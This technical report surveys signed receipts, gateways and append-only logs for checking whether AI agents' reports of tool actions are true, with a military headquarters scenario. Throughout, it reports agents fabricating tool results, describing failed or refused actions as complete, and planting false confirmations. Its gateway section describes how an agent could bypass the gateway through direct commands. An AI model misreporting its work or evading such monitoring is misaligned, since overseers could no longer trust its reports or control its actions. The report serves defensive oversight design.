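Many units hardly used the system. In Route Fifty's *DOD hustles on DMS* (2000), a Navy official complained that DMS had "not always been user-friendly", that it lacked tools for creating address lists, and that the Navy had to pay for two systems at once. The Inspector General's auditors found that users struggled to find addresses in the directory and that some had no formal training.

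Even the reports on the system's adoption were misleading. The Pentagon called a unit "functional" if it could send and receive signed and encrypted DMS messages, and "operational" if it had stopped sending messages through AUTODIN. A unit could meet both definitions without using DMS for its work. Some units had sent only test messages, and in others the staff did not know which computer had the software. Monthly reports from Europe and the Pacific listed more than 95% of Air Force accounts as both functional and operational, but the Air Force units the auditors visited did not use DMS for all their messages.

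The Inspector General put the cost of the programme at about $9 billion by September 2002, of which $6.65 billion went on phasing out AUTODIN and $2.44 billion on investment in DMS and its running costs. The Pentagon had hoped to save $453 million, but instead faced a loss of at least $266 million by 2013. Nextgov's *12 years, $1.6 billion and counting* (2001) reported that the Pentagon was spending $30 million a year to maintain AUTODIN, while the Inspector General cited a late-1980s study that put its operating cost above $700 million a year. The two figures probably differ because they cover different expenses.

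In 2006, Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $750 million to maintain DMS for ten years. Route Fifty's *Lockheed Martin wins DMS extension* (2006) gives the company's figure of more than 6 million messages a month. At that volume, the full contract would come to about a dollar a message. None of these sums separates the cost of signatures or receipts from that of the rest of the system.

The military seems to have retired DMS gradually. DISA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2007) shows development funding falling from $11.2 million in fiscal 2007 to zero the next year, though maintenance continued. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *Organizational Messaging Service* (2025) names a different service as the system of record for all official messages between US military organisations. An earlier edition described DMS, according to a notice from the Defense Logistics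 Agency (DLA).

The new service routes messages through three gateway centres. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the service's auditing and tracing provide non-repudiation of the sending organisation, but they do not promise the same for the receiving organisation. If unit B denied receiving an order, an investigator might have DISA's trace of the message but no receipt signed by unit B, and would have to trust the people who run the gateways.

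## Receipts signed by the software that runs the agent (NabaOS)

An agent's runtime carries out each tool call or passes it on, and it sees the reply. It can therefore issue a receipt itself, whereas an e-mail receipt has to come from the recipient's software. NabaOS, which Basu described in March 2026, is a runtime that uses this access to check the agent. Basu wanted to stop personal assistants from inventing results, so the scheme checks the language model and assumes the runtime is trustworthy.

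### From request to annotated answer

Suppose a staff officer asks the headquarters agent to send out the airspace restriction and report back.

1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime executes it.
2. The runtime builds a receipt, signs it with a key that the model never sees, and stores it.
3. The runtime gives the model the officer's request, the tool's raw output and the receipt's identifier. It adds an instruction to label every factual claim in the reply.
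4. The model writes its reply and attaches a list of claims. Each entry has a label for the kind of evidence behind the claim and the identifier of a receipt.
5. A checking program verifies each cited receipt and compares the claim with its contents.
6. The officer sees the reply with a rating: fully verified, mostly verified, partial, unreliable or ungrounded.

The receipt for the message to unit B would look like this:

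| Field | Content | Part of the signed string? |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier | Yes |
| tool_name | The tool that sends restrictions | Yes |
| input_hash | SHA-256 hash of the inputs | Yes |
| output_hash | SHA-256 hash of the raw output | Yes |
| timestamp_ms | The time on the runtime's clock | Yes |
| result_count | The number of results, here 1 | No |
| facts | Selected items, such as "status: rejected" | No |
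| duration_ms | How long the call took | No |
| signature | The HMAC tag | |

An adapter, a piece of code written for each tool, extracts the facts, such as a sender, a price or a date. According to the NabaOS documentation, each added tool has its own list of receipt fields. The sample entry for a video converter lists two hashes, the duration and the exit code, which shows whether the program reported success. At the headquarters, somebody would have to decide to include "status" in the receipt for a restriction. Otherwise, the checker would have nothing to compare with the claim that unit B accepted the restriction.

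Basu took the labels for claims from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies sources of knowledge.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | "Unit A accepted the restriction" | The receipt exists, its tag is valid, and its count and facts agree with the claim |
| Inference | "Unit A's aircraft will stay clear" | The facts behind the inference are in the receipts |
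| Cited source | "The weather service expects cloud" | The runtime really fetched that source |
| Absence | "Nobody has queried the order" | The search returned no results |
| Ungrounded | "This should not delay the operation" | Nothing; the program flags the claim |

The paper also lists a sixth kind, comparison, but its description of the checking stage includes no procedure for it. The separate label for inferences is useful because a true-or-false check would have to either accept a reasonable guess as fact or reject it. When a claim contradicts a receipt, the runtime either blocks the reply or delivers it with a warning, depending on the operator's settings.

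### The benchmark

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. Each had a request, simulated tool output and a reply. In 600 scenarios the reply was correct. In the other 1,200, Basu had altered a correct reply to introduce an error, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". The comparison included five baselines, one of which did nothing:

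| Method | How it works | Errors detected | False positives | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | Delivers every reply | 0% | 0% | None |
| Self-consistency | Asks the model twice and flags differences | 45% | 12% | 3–5 s |
| Grounding | Measures how closely each claim resembles the tool output | 52% | 18% | 1–2 s |
| Pattern rules | Searches for signs such as mismatched numbers | 35% | 8% | 2 ms |
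| Trained classifier | Predicts errors from features of the reply | 68% | 10% | 50 ms |
| NabaOS | Compares labelled claims with receipts | 91% | 4% | 12 ms |

NabaOS had an advantage over most of these methods, since it could look up counts and facts in a structured record while they worked mainly from the text. Its detection rate varied with the type of error:

| Injected error | Detected by NabaOS |
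|---|---|
| A call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

### Problems with the figures

Each type of error appeared 200 times, so the overall detection rate should be the average of the six rates, which is about 87%. The reported 91% would mean about 46 more detections. The rates for the four languages, from 88.7% for Chinese to 92.8% for English, average 90.8%, close to the reported figure. But the breakdowns by error type and by language cover the same 1,200 replies, so their averages should match. The discrepancy is larger for the pattern rules, which detected 35% of errors overall, according to Basu, but average 24.5% across the six types. NabaOS still beats the other methods on every type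 for which the paper gives figures.

The check missed 5.8% of invented calls, which is also puzzling. Basu created these errors by citing an identifier with no receipt and calls the check deterministic, so it should have caught all of them. Basu does not explain why it didn't.

The 12 ms probably doesn't include all of the checking. To detect a fabricated source, NabaOS fetches the cited page again, and Basu estimates that such cross-checks take 200 to 500 ms. Even if only the 200 scenarios with fabricated sources needed a cross-check, and each took 200 ms, the checks would add about 22 ms to the average over all 1,800 scenarios, which is more than the 12 ms.

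Some checks also depend on the model's cooperation. About 92% of replies from Claude models included the required labels, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for models with downloadable weights. NabaOS treats an unlabelled reply as entirely ungrounded. If the benchmark had counted those ratings as alarms, even Claude's rate would have produced more than 4% false positives. Presumably the test replies already had labels, or the count ignored missing labels. If a model labels an inference as tool output, the checker can only make a rough comparison with the receipt. Invented calls and wrong counts are easier to detect because NabaOS doesn't need labels to find them.

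Among the answers rated "fully verified", 98.7% were correct. The table behind this figure counts claims, although the paper's text refers to responses. If 98.7% is the rate per claim and errors are independent, a report with four claims would be entirely correct about 95% of the time. Basu attributes most of the 1.3% that were wrong to bad data from the tools, so the error rate depends on how often the simulated tools were wrong. A headquarters with less reliable tools would get a worse figure.

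Even at a rate of 4%, false alarms could far outnumber the real errors caught. In the earlier illustration, six reports in a thousand were false. NabaOS would catch five or six of them and raise about 40 alarms over correct reports, so staff would investigate roughly seven false alarms for each real error caught. In blocking mode, it would also hold up those 40 correct reports.

The benchmark has no scenarios in which the agent leaves a failed call out of its reply, which agents often did in the tests by Guo and colleagues. NabaOS can in principle detect a receipt that the reply never cites, but Basu does not report how well this works. The checker would also need a way to tell which omissions matter, because agents often make calls that are not worth mentioning.

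### What the tag protects

As printed in the paper, the tag on a receipt is

*t* = HMAC(*K*, id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms)

Basu says that changing the result count would invalidate it, but this string includes neither the count nor the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change unit B's status from "rejected" to "accepted", and the tag would still verify. The program that checks the agent's claims reads exactly these unprotected fields.

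The output hash partly fixes this. If the headquarters has kept the tool's raw output, an auditor can hash it, confirm that the hash matches the one in the receipt, and run the same version of the adapter on the output to recover the original status. But keeping every output means guarding a second store of possibly classified text. Including the count and facts in the signed string would be simpler.

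The gap does not affect NabaOS's main purpose, because the model cannot edit receipts and the check happens moments after the runtime writes them, but it matters when an investigator opens the file months later. The receipts also do not form a hash chain, so the investigator could not tell from them whether any had been deleted.

ZeroClaw's *Tool Receipts* describes another runtime, based on Basu's paper, that closes the first gap. Its tag covers the tool's name, the arguments, the whole result and the time, and adds less than a millisecond to each call. ZeroClaw also issues receipts for calls that it blocked, so a reader has to look at the result to know whether the tool ran. The runtime can print receipts below the agent's reply, but the documentation doesn't describe any step that compares the reply with the results, so a false sentence could appear above a valid receipt.

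### Errors from working agents

Altered replies may be easier to catch than agents' own errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 and earlier on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tasks. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool result without having made any tool call.

Much of the problem came from the test software. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The software accepted the answer and never executed the request. A runtime can prevent this by rejecting any answer that arrives with an unexecuted request. If NabaOS did accept such an answer, no receipt would support it.

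The checker must still recognise which sentences are claims about a tool. Gurram wrote a rule to find such claims without labels from the model. The rule was rarely wrong when it flagged a reply, but it found only 66% of the cases that a language model judge identified.

Comparing numbers is also harder in ordinary prose than in a benchmark. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool results. It withheld 62 answers from GPT-4o-mini, but in a separate run without the monitor, the same model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. The monitor withheld some answers because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as data. The scoring was rough, but the same problem could arise in military reports, which are full of dates, grid references and paragraph numbers.

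A claim can also agree with its receipt when the call was wrong. Gurram secretly changed one input in the agent's first call, such as London to Manchester, and compared each run with an unaltered run of the same task. Across 1,085 pairs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without errors, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, and the agents seldom repeated the call with the right input. NabaOS would issue a genuine receipt for the Manchester weather, and the temperature in the reply would match it. If the headquarters agent sent unit A the wrong coordinates, the claim "unit A accepted the restriction" would also pass. To catch this, a program would have to compare the inputs with the officer's request, but the receipt contains only a hash of the inputs.

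An agent can also make false statements inside a tool call. In one test from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent told a new employee by e-mail that the staff handbook was attached, but its call included no attachment. NabaOS checks the reply to the user, so it would confirm that the agent sent the e-mail but would not examine the sentence about the handbook.

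Another agent in that evaluation reported a flight booking as complete without checking the page. It then created two real calendar entries that described the flights as confirmed. Receipts for those entries would be valid. If a second agent later read the calendar, the tool output would include the false confirmation, and NabaOS could rate a report based on it "fully verified". The same could happen at a headquarters where agents write to and read from a shared status board.

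### Who can rely on a receipt

The tag on a NabaOS receipt is a message authentication code (MAC), and anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. The headquarters can therefore use the tag to confirm that the model did not write the receipt, but an outside investigator cannot rule out that the headquarters forged it.

ZeroClaw states that third parties cannot verify its receipts. Its key exists only in memory and changes whenever the main program restarts, which protects the key from theft but means that nobody can check old receipts after a restart. Digital signatures are better suited to an inquiry, and *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a receipt format that uses them. A dishonest operator could still sign a false receipt, so some designs have the receiving service sign.

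Neither kind of key helps when a tool gives a false reply, because the runtime would sign the reply and the checker would confirm the agent's claim that repeats it. Basu says NabaOS does not protect against faulty tools and warns that a malicious tool operator could get false information rated "fully verified". The label "matches the tool's reply" would be safer for an officer in a hurry.

### Why Basu prefers receipts to zero-knowledge proofs

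A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation followed its rules without revealing the private data that went into it. A company could use one to prove that a particular model wrote a particular reply while keeping the model itself secret.

Basu makes three objections to using these proofs for interactive agents. First, they are slow. zkAgent takes minutes per query, and zkLLM is reported to be thousands of times slower than running the model alone. Second, they need specialised graphics processors, whereas NabaOS runs on any machine. Faster methods could weaken both of these objections. Third, a proof shows only that the model ran correctly, and a model that runs correctly can still write a false sentence. A valid proof for the headquarters agent would show that the stated model had produced the words "all complete", but not that this was true of unit B.

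This is a good reason to use receipts against invented results, but the two techniques address different kinds of dishonesty. A proof, unlike a receipt with a MAC, can convince someone who distrusts the operator, such as a ministry that suspects a contractor of substituting a cheaper model. Basu accepts that an operator could combine the two. Even then, the ministry would have to trust the contractor about what the tools had returned.

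### The headquarters report under NabaOS

In the original example, the runtime would hold four receipts: "accepted" for units A and C, "rejected" for unit B, and "accepted" for the drone's control station. Whether NabaOS caught the false report would depend on how the agent worded and labelled it.

| Statement | Relevant receipt | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Unit B accepted the restriction" | Status: rejected | Caught, if the adapter records the status |
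| "All complete", labelled as tool output | Four receipts, one with a rejection | Caught only if the checker connects "all" with unit B |
| "All complete", labelled as an inference | The same four | May pass as an inference, because the receipts it cites exist |
| "The drone is in its new orbit", labelled as an inference | Status: accepted | May pass as an inference |

NabaOS reliably catches only the specific claim about unit B. It would also catch a claim to have sent a message if the agent had never made the call. Vaguer reports contain less to compare with the receipts, so a headquarters using this scheme should require one line per action, each with its receipt number.

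It could go further and have the runtime fill in those lines from the receipts. "Unit B: rejected" would then appear regardless of what the agent wrote, and the agent would supply only the commentary. The drone's line would read "accepted" until a second call to the control station returned the current orbit. The checker could then compare that orbit with the one the staff had ordered.

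## Receipts signed by a gateway in front of the tools (Acta and AARM)

A headquarters can also move the signing from the agent's runtime to a gateway that every tool call must pass through. The gateway checks each call against a set of rules and signs a receipt for its decision.

In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) proposes Acta, a format for these receipts whose latest version dates from August 2026. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) specifies how the gateway should behave and what it should record.

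### The fields of an Acta receipt

An Acta gateway usually runs between an agent and a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and neither the protocol nor the server has to change. For the restriction to unit B, its decision receipt could contain:

| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| type | "protectmcp:decision" | Yes |
| issued_at | The time on the gateway's clock | Yes |
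| issuer_id | An identifier for the gateway's key | Yes |
| tool_name | The tool that sends restrictions | Yes |
| decision | "allow", "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval" | Yes |
| reason | A code, such as "policy_block" | No |
| policy_digest | A hash of the rules in force | No |
| payload_digest | The hash and size of the call's input or output | No |
| previousReceiptHash | A link to the receipt before | No |

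Farley forbids tool inputs in receipts, to keep sensitive material out of the log. A receipt with only the required fields would therefore not name unit B, and the receipts for units A, B and C might differ only in their times. The headquarters would need to add the payload digest to each receipt and keep the inputs outside the receipts, so that an investigator could match the inputs to the digest. It should leave out the digest field's optional preview, which holds the first 256 characters of the data and could copy the start of a classified order into the log.

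The policy digest lets an investigator check which rules the gateway reported applying. The gateway hashes each rule file separately, lists the file names and hashes, and then hashes the list. Anyone who has the files can repeat the calculation and compare the results, but the digest alone doesn't show what the rules were.

### Fixed serialisation, signatures and links

A signature covers bytes, not meaning. Acta receipts are in JSON, a text format in which the order of the fields and the spaces between them make no difference to the data. These two lines are equivalent:

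`{"tool_name": "send_restriction", "decision": "allow"}`

`{"decision":"allow","tool_name":"send_restriction"}`

Their bytes differ, however, so a signature on one fails on the other. If a database reordered the fields when it stored a receipt, an honest receipt would look like a forgery. Acta therefore requires the signer and the checker to convert the payload, the part that holds the fields above, into a fixed form called JCS, with the field names sorted and the spaces removed. The signature is then

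*s* = Sign(*sk*, JCS(payload))

Every implementation must support the Ed25519 signature algorithm. It produces digital signatures, whereas a NabaOS tag is a MAC. For new systems, Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

Getting everyone to sign the same bytes has been difficult. In an early version, one part required signing a hash of the payload, while other parts required signing the payload itself. Farley corrected this, but Michael Msebenzi then built an independent checker and found another contradiction about which bytes to sign. The August version resolves that too, but it still allows an older receipt layout with a different signing rule, so a checker has to identify the layout before it can verify a receipt.

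The checker must also get the gateway's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, because a forger could include their own key in a fake receipt.

Each link is a hash of the whole previous receipt, including its signature:

previousReceiptHash = SHA-256(JCS(previous receipt))

As with any hash chain, an operator can remove the latest receipt without breaking a link, and Farley points out that this is usually the receipt an operator would most like to hide. Under Acta, a checker may report only that the receipts it has are intact, unless it also has a signed count of the receipts and the last hash.

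### Refusals, approvals and outcomes in AARM

Errico requires the gateway to be capable of five decisions, and to sign a receipt whichever one it makes.

| Decision | What the gateway does | Possible use at the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Forwards the call unchanged | A routine restriction to unit A |
| Deny | Blocks the call | An order to an address outside the command |
| Modify | Changes the inputs, then forwards the call | Removing an annex that the recipient may not see |
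| Step up | Waits for a person to approve | Moving the drone |
| Defer | Waits for more information | A restriction that conflicts with an earlier one |

Receipts for refused calls are useful because an agent may report a refused order as sent. A deferred call produces one receipt with the reason for the delay and a later one with the final decision. If nobody resolves the deferral in time, the gateway refuses the call by default. If the agent writes "all complete" while the restriction to unit B is still deferred, no call has failed, but the deferral receipt shows that the order has not left the headquarters.

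An AARM receipt also identifies the person the agent is acting for, the agent itself, its service account and its permissions. If someone approved the call, the receipt includes the approver's identity, their decision and the time they made it. After the call is executed, the receipt has to include the result and any error details.

The gateway signs the approval on the approver's behalf. Errico does not require the approver's own signature, so an officer could later deny having approved the drone's move. A genuine approval may also be uninformed. Errico cites research showing that attackers can make an approval prompt differ from the action that follows, and warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without proper review.

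Errico requires the receipt to contain the call's inputs but does not specify whether, for a modified call, these are the original inputs or the changed ones. A headquarters would need both sets of inputs to compare what the agent asked for with what unit B received.

An AARM receipt includes the inputs and the session history, while an Acta receipt leaves them out. An investigator can therefore read the order directly in an AARM receipt, but the log may need the same protection as the orders themselves. An Acta receipt is safer to give to an outside auditor, but the auditor needs another data store to interpret it. As a compromise, Acta has an optional "commitment mode", in which the receipt holds one hash for a set of fields and its owner can later reveal a single field and prove that it belongs to that set.

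A product can follow AARM without recording all of these fields. Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026), the version 1.0 text published under an industry working group, requires only the original action, the decision, the time, the policy context and the agent's identity. This minimum omits the responsible human, the approver and the outcome, so a headquarters buying a gateway should ask for those fields by name.

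### Permission and execution

Farley writes that an "allow" receipt "records permission, not performance". The gateway can sign it before forwarding the call, so the receipt does not prove that anyone sent the request, which is the weakest meaning of "done". A missing execution receipt does not prove that nothing happened either, since the gateway may have crashed after forwarding the call.

Farley addresses this with a second receipt, issued after the tool replies, that ties the decision to the observed outcome. But none of Acta's six receipt types has a field for whether a call succeeded, so implementers have to add one themselves. One type includes a "task_completed" event, but Acta has no rule about what the gateway must check before signing it. If the gateway took that event from the agent, it could put a valid signature on an unverified claim of "all complete".

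*Vaara Receipt*, another 2026 draft, pairs each decision with its execution receipt, which would help an auditor find decisions with no recorded result. Agent Receipts (2026), an open-source project with its own signing gateway, includes an outcome such as "success" in its sample receipts.

Even a receipt that includes an outcome records only what the tool returned to the gateway. Errico distinguishes a call's output, the value the tool returns, from its effect, the change in the outside system. For the drone, the gateway would sign only the output, "accepted".

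### A call that times out

Suppose the gateway allows the restriction to unit C at 14:00:00, signs a decision receipt and forwards the call. After 30 seconds without a reply, it signs an execution receipt with the result "timeout". At least three sequences of events fit these two receipts:

| What happened | Does unit C have the restriction? |
|---|---|
| The network lost the request | No |
| Unit C stored the restriction, but the network lost the reply | Yes |
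| Unit C's system was busy and stored the restriction two minutes later | Not at 14:00:30, but yes at 14:02:30 |

The accurate status is "unknown". If the receipt format offered only "success" and "failed", the gateway would have to record a result it couldn't confirm. The staff might then send the order again after a "failed" receipt, or assume after a "success" receipt that unit C's aircraft would stay clear.

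AARM's rule of refusing a call when time runs out applies while the gateway is waiting for an approval or more information, before anything has reached unit C. It does not help here, because refusing a call has no effect once the gateway has forwarded it.

The headquarters should instead query unit C's system for a restriction with that identifier. This query is a new tool call with its own receipts, and its result could confirm that the restriction was stored. A "no" at 14:01 would be inconclusive, because the system might still store the restriction at 14:02. If the headquarters has to resend the order, it should reuse the identifier so that unit C can recognise a duplicate.

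Repeating a drone command can be more dangerous. "Fly orbit 7" has the same result if the drone receives it twice, but "move the orbit five kilometres north" could move it ten kilometres. The staff would have to check the drone's position before repeating the move command.

### Auditing programs that read the receipts

Receipts can correct a false report only if somebody reads them. In *Verifiability-First Agents*, separate programs called audit agents read the receipts while the main agent works. They compare its actions with a written specification of its goals and limits, using fixed rules, a statistical classifier and a comparison of meaning. If their combined score falls below a threshold, the system can ask the agent to justify its actions, restrict its tools or pause it. The system also signs the justification, but it is still the agent's own account.

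The receipts contain only hashes of the inputs, so a rule can detect the use of a forbidden tool but not an order with the wrong coordinates.

The researchers tested the system in 150 episodes, with fairly small models that could search, run code and edit files. The paper's results table compares it with two alternatives:

| Measure | No verification | Ordinary log monitoring | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
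| Average time to detect a violation | 35.4 s | 21.8 s | 11.9 s |
| Average time from detection to remedy | 18.9 s | 11.3 s | 9.2 s |
| Episodes with a perfectly reconstructed sequence of actions | 62% | 73% | 85% |
| False alarms | 15% | 12% | 9% |

The paper's text does not match this table. The text gives a 12.4% reduction in detection time compared with log monitoring, whereas the table implies 45%. The text also gives a remedy time of about six seconds and a false alarm rate below 7%. The paper defines reconstruction in terms of signed receipts, so it is unclear how the system with no verification achieved 62%.

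The 85% is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that no operation can escape detection. If every action left a receipt, an auditor should have been able to reconstruct every episode. The paper does not explain what went wrong in the other 15%.

Detection took 13.4 seconds longer when the researchers removed the receipts and 9.8 seconds longer when they removed the audit agents. This suggests that the receipts helped, but the paper gives no margins of error. The researchers also measured an increase in running time of less than 6.5%.

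The paper does not report how many violations the system missed, or whether it caught false claims of completion. Its abstract introduces a benchmark, OPERA, for testing resistance to stealthy behaviour and planted instructions, but the paper gives no results for it. The proposals to exchange signed evidence between organisations and to add zero-knowledge proofs are also untested.

### Calls that take another route

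A gateway is easy to add. Errico notes that the agent's software may need only a new address for its tools, and the Agent Receipts gateway can wrap an existing tool server with one command. In *Every MCP Tool Call My AI Makes Now Gets a Signed Receipt*, Jongerius describes connecting an agent to GitHub, a code-hosting service, through an early version of that gateway. The session exposed two bugs, which the agent reported to GitHub through the gateway, so those reports also got receipts. Jongerius develops the project, and the demonstration did not test the gateway against an agent trying to avoid it.

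Such an agent might be able to bypass the gateway in several ways. Errico lists direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands among the actions that a protocol gateway does not cover. Acta gateways often run on the same computer as the agent, so an agent that can run commands there may be able to start the tool server itself, without the gateway.

The headquarters can reduce this risk by giving the passwords for the units' message systems only to the gateway and blocking every other network route. It could also monitor the operating system, which would show a connection that bypassed the gateway. Errico warns that this monitoring doesn't show what an action means or what encrypted traffic contains. It might show that the agent contacted unit B's computer, but not which order the agent sent.

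Agent Receipts warns developers to keep the signing key out of the agent's own process and provides a separate program to hold it. The gateway's administrator could still sign false receipts. Forgery would be harder if both the gateway and the receiving service signed each receipt.

AARM requires calls to stop if the gateway is unavailable, so a fault there could also prevent the agent from sending any orders. Staff would need another way to send urgent restrictions, and those messages would leave no gateway receipts. Errico estimates that checking simple rules can take less than a millisecond, while comparing an action's meaning with the original request may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but has not measured the delay the gateway causes in normal operation.

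### Standing of Acta and AARM

Neither specification is an adopted internet standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) listed Farley's June version as an individual submission with no responsible area director. The August version is also an independent draft, due to expire on 2 March 2027. Farley lists 11 implementations, but eight come from Farley's own organisations, ScopeBlind and Veritas Acta. The other three, from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Sigstore project, read receipts, evaluate rules or record when a receipt existed, but do not issue receipts.

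AARM began as a paper by one author and is now backed by an industry group. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) reports that the software company Vanta contributed the specification to the alliance's foundation in April. Errico still leads its development, and version 2.0 is planned. Companies that claim conformance must submit evidence to the working group, including some from real use. Resilient Cyber's *AARM and the Case for Standardizing* reports that some implementations already conform, though its author helps lead the group.

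## Append-only logs that expose deletion (CloudTrail and Certificate Transparency)

A gateway's operators can delete its newest receipts without breaking the chain, and nobody can detect the deletion unless someone else has recorded the latest hash. The operator of an append-only log can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Amazon's CloudTrail and the public logs of Certificate Transparency both work this way, but they differ in who can check the evidence.

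### What CloudTrail records

CloudTrail is the logging service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Customers use AWS by sending calls to its services. According to AWS, CloudTrail records calls whether a person makes them on the website or a program sends them. Each record, called an event, gives the caller's identity, the service, the action, the inputs and parts of the response.

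To keep a lasting record, the customer sets up a trail, which sends events to storage that the customer chooses. Suppose the headquarters stores each airspace restriction as a file on AWS for the units to collect. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* lists four types of event, only one of which a trail records by default:

| Type of event | Example at the headquarters | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
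| Management | Someone deletes the whole storage area | Yes |
| Data | The agent writes the file for unit B | No |
| Network activity | A network rule blocks a call to the storage service | No |
| Insights | The number of calls suddenly rises | No |

With the default settings, an auditor who found no record of the file for unit B could not conclude that the agent had skipped the order. The headquarters would have to switch on data events, which cost extra.

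According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, CloudTrail delivers an event to the log about five minutes after the call on average, but AWS does not guarantee this time. If the agent reports at 14:01 that it has just stored the order, an empty log at 14:02 does not show that the report is false. Events in a log file appear in no particular sequence, and CloudTrail occasionally delivers one twice. An auditor checking whether the agent sent an order twice therefore has to compare the event identifiers.

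Administrators with the right permissions can stop or delete a CloudTrail trail, but AWS still keeps the last 90 days of management events for every account. An organisation with several accounts can run one trail for all of them from its central account, and the other accounts can see that trail but not change it. The organisation could then run the agent in one of those other accounts and have a different office manage the trail.

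### How the integrity files work

CloudTrail delivers log files to the customer's own storage, where an administrator could edit or delete them. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how the service makes such changes detectable:

1. CloudTrail computes a SHA-256 hash of each log file it delivers.
2. Every hour, it creates a digest file that lists the past hour's log files and their hashes.
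3. It includes the signature of the previous digest file in the new one.
4. It signs the new digest file with a private key. Each AWS region, a geographic group of data centres, has its own key pair.

Leaving out file names and other details, the digest for hour *i* and its signature are:

*D*ᵢ = (H(*f*₁), …, H(*f*ₙ), *s*ᵢ₋₁)

*s*ᵢ = Sign(*sk*, *D*ᵢ)

AWS's checking tool starts with the latest digest in the chosen period and works backwards. AWS lists the tool's messages, which imply these results:

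| Change to the files | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a log file | The hash does not match |
| Someone deletes a log file | The tool cannot find a file that the digest lists |
| Someone edits a digest file | The signature fails, and the tool cannot check that hour's log files |
| Someone deletes a digest file | The tool reports a period that it cannot check |
| Someone adds a false log file | No warning, because the tool checks only files that a digest lists |

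In AWS's sample run, one of 23 digest files has an invalid signature, yet the summary ends "63/63 log files valid". The count apparently omits the log files that the tool could not check, so a hurried reader might not notice that some went unchecked.

According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, new trails that customers create on the website produce digest files by default, but somebody still has to run the check. The digests protect a log file only after delivery, and they cannot restore one that has been deleted. AWS could in principle omit an event or sign a false one, and the customer might have nothing to compare the record with. AWS has little reason to lie about unit B, but it would have a motive if an AWS fault had lost the order.

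### Certificate Transparency

Website certificates raised the same problem of trust, because browsers rely on many certificate authorities to vouch for websites' public keys. A careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate that lets a criminal impersonate someone else's site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs in which anyone can see the certificates that authorities have issued. The logs give a website's owner a chance to notice a bad certificate, but they do not stop an authority from issuing one.

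When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which is the log operator's promise to add the certificate. Chrome and Safari require several of these timestamps, usually from different logs, before they accept a certificate, so if an authority skips the logs, its certificates don't work in those browsers. A military system could use the same rule. If unit B's computer refused any order without a log's timestamp, an agent would have to submit an order to a log before the computer would accept it.

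In the older design, however, a log may issue the promise some time before it adds the certificate. Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that also runs logs, describes a newer design that doesn't allow this delay.

### Proving that a log contains a record

Certificate Transparency logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row combines the two hashes below it. Here is a tree for eight records:

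```
                  root
             /            \
         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
    |    |  |    |    |    |  |    |
    1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

The letters *a* to *h* are the hashes of the eight records, *ab* is the hash of *a* and *b* together, and so on up to the root. The log signs the root along with the number of records and the time. This signed statement is called a tree head.

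Suppose record 3 says that unit B rejected the restriction. To prove that the log contains it, the operator gives an auditor the record and three hashes: *d*, *ab* and *efgh*. The auditor computes:

- *c* = H(0, record 3)
- *cd* = H(1, *c*, *d*)
- *abcd* = H(1, *ab*, *cd*)
- root = H(1, *abcd*, *efgh*)

If the result matches the signed root, record 3 is in the tree. The 0 and 1 keep records distinct from the hashes higher up, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

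Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to this inclusion proof. In a log of a million records, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. With a simple hash chain, proving that the first of a million entries leads to the latest hash would require the contents of all the others. The tree also lets the auditor check record 3 without reading the other seven orders.

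### Proving that nobody rewrote the log

A consistency proof shows that an older log is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose an auditor kept the tree head from when the log had six records and the root was H(1, *abcd*, *ef*). The log now has eight records, and the operator supplies *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*.

The auditor combines *abcd* with *ef* and checks the result against the old root. The auditor then combines *ef* with *gh* into *efgh*, combines that with *abcd*, and checks the result against the new root. If both results match, the first six records are unchanged, and everything new is under *gh*.

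If the operator had altered record 2 in the meantime, the hash *abcd* would have changed. The operator would then need a single value of *abcd* that fitted both roots, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Deleting record 6 would fail in the same way. Under the limit given by Laurie and colleagues, a proof for a million records contains at most 21 hashes.

This works only if the auditor has kept the old tree head. In Certificate Transparency, programs called monitors collect tree heads, download the entries and recompute the roots.

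### Different logs for different readers

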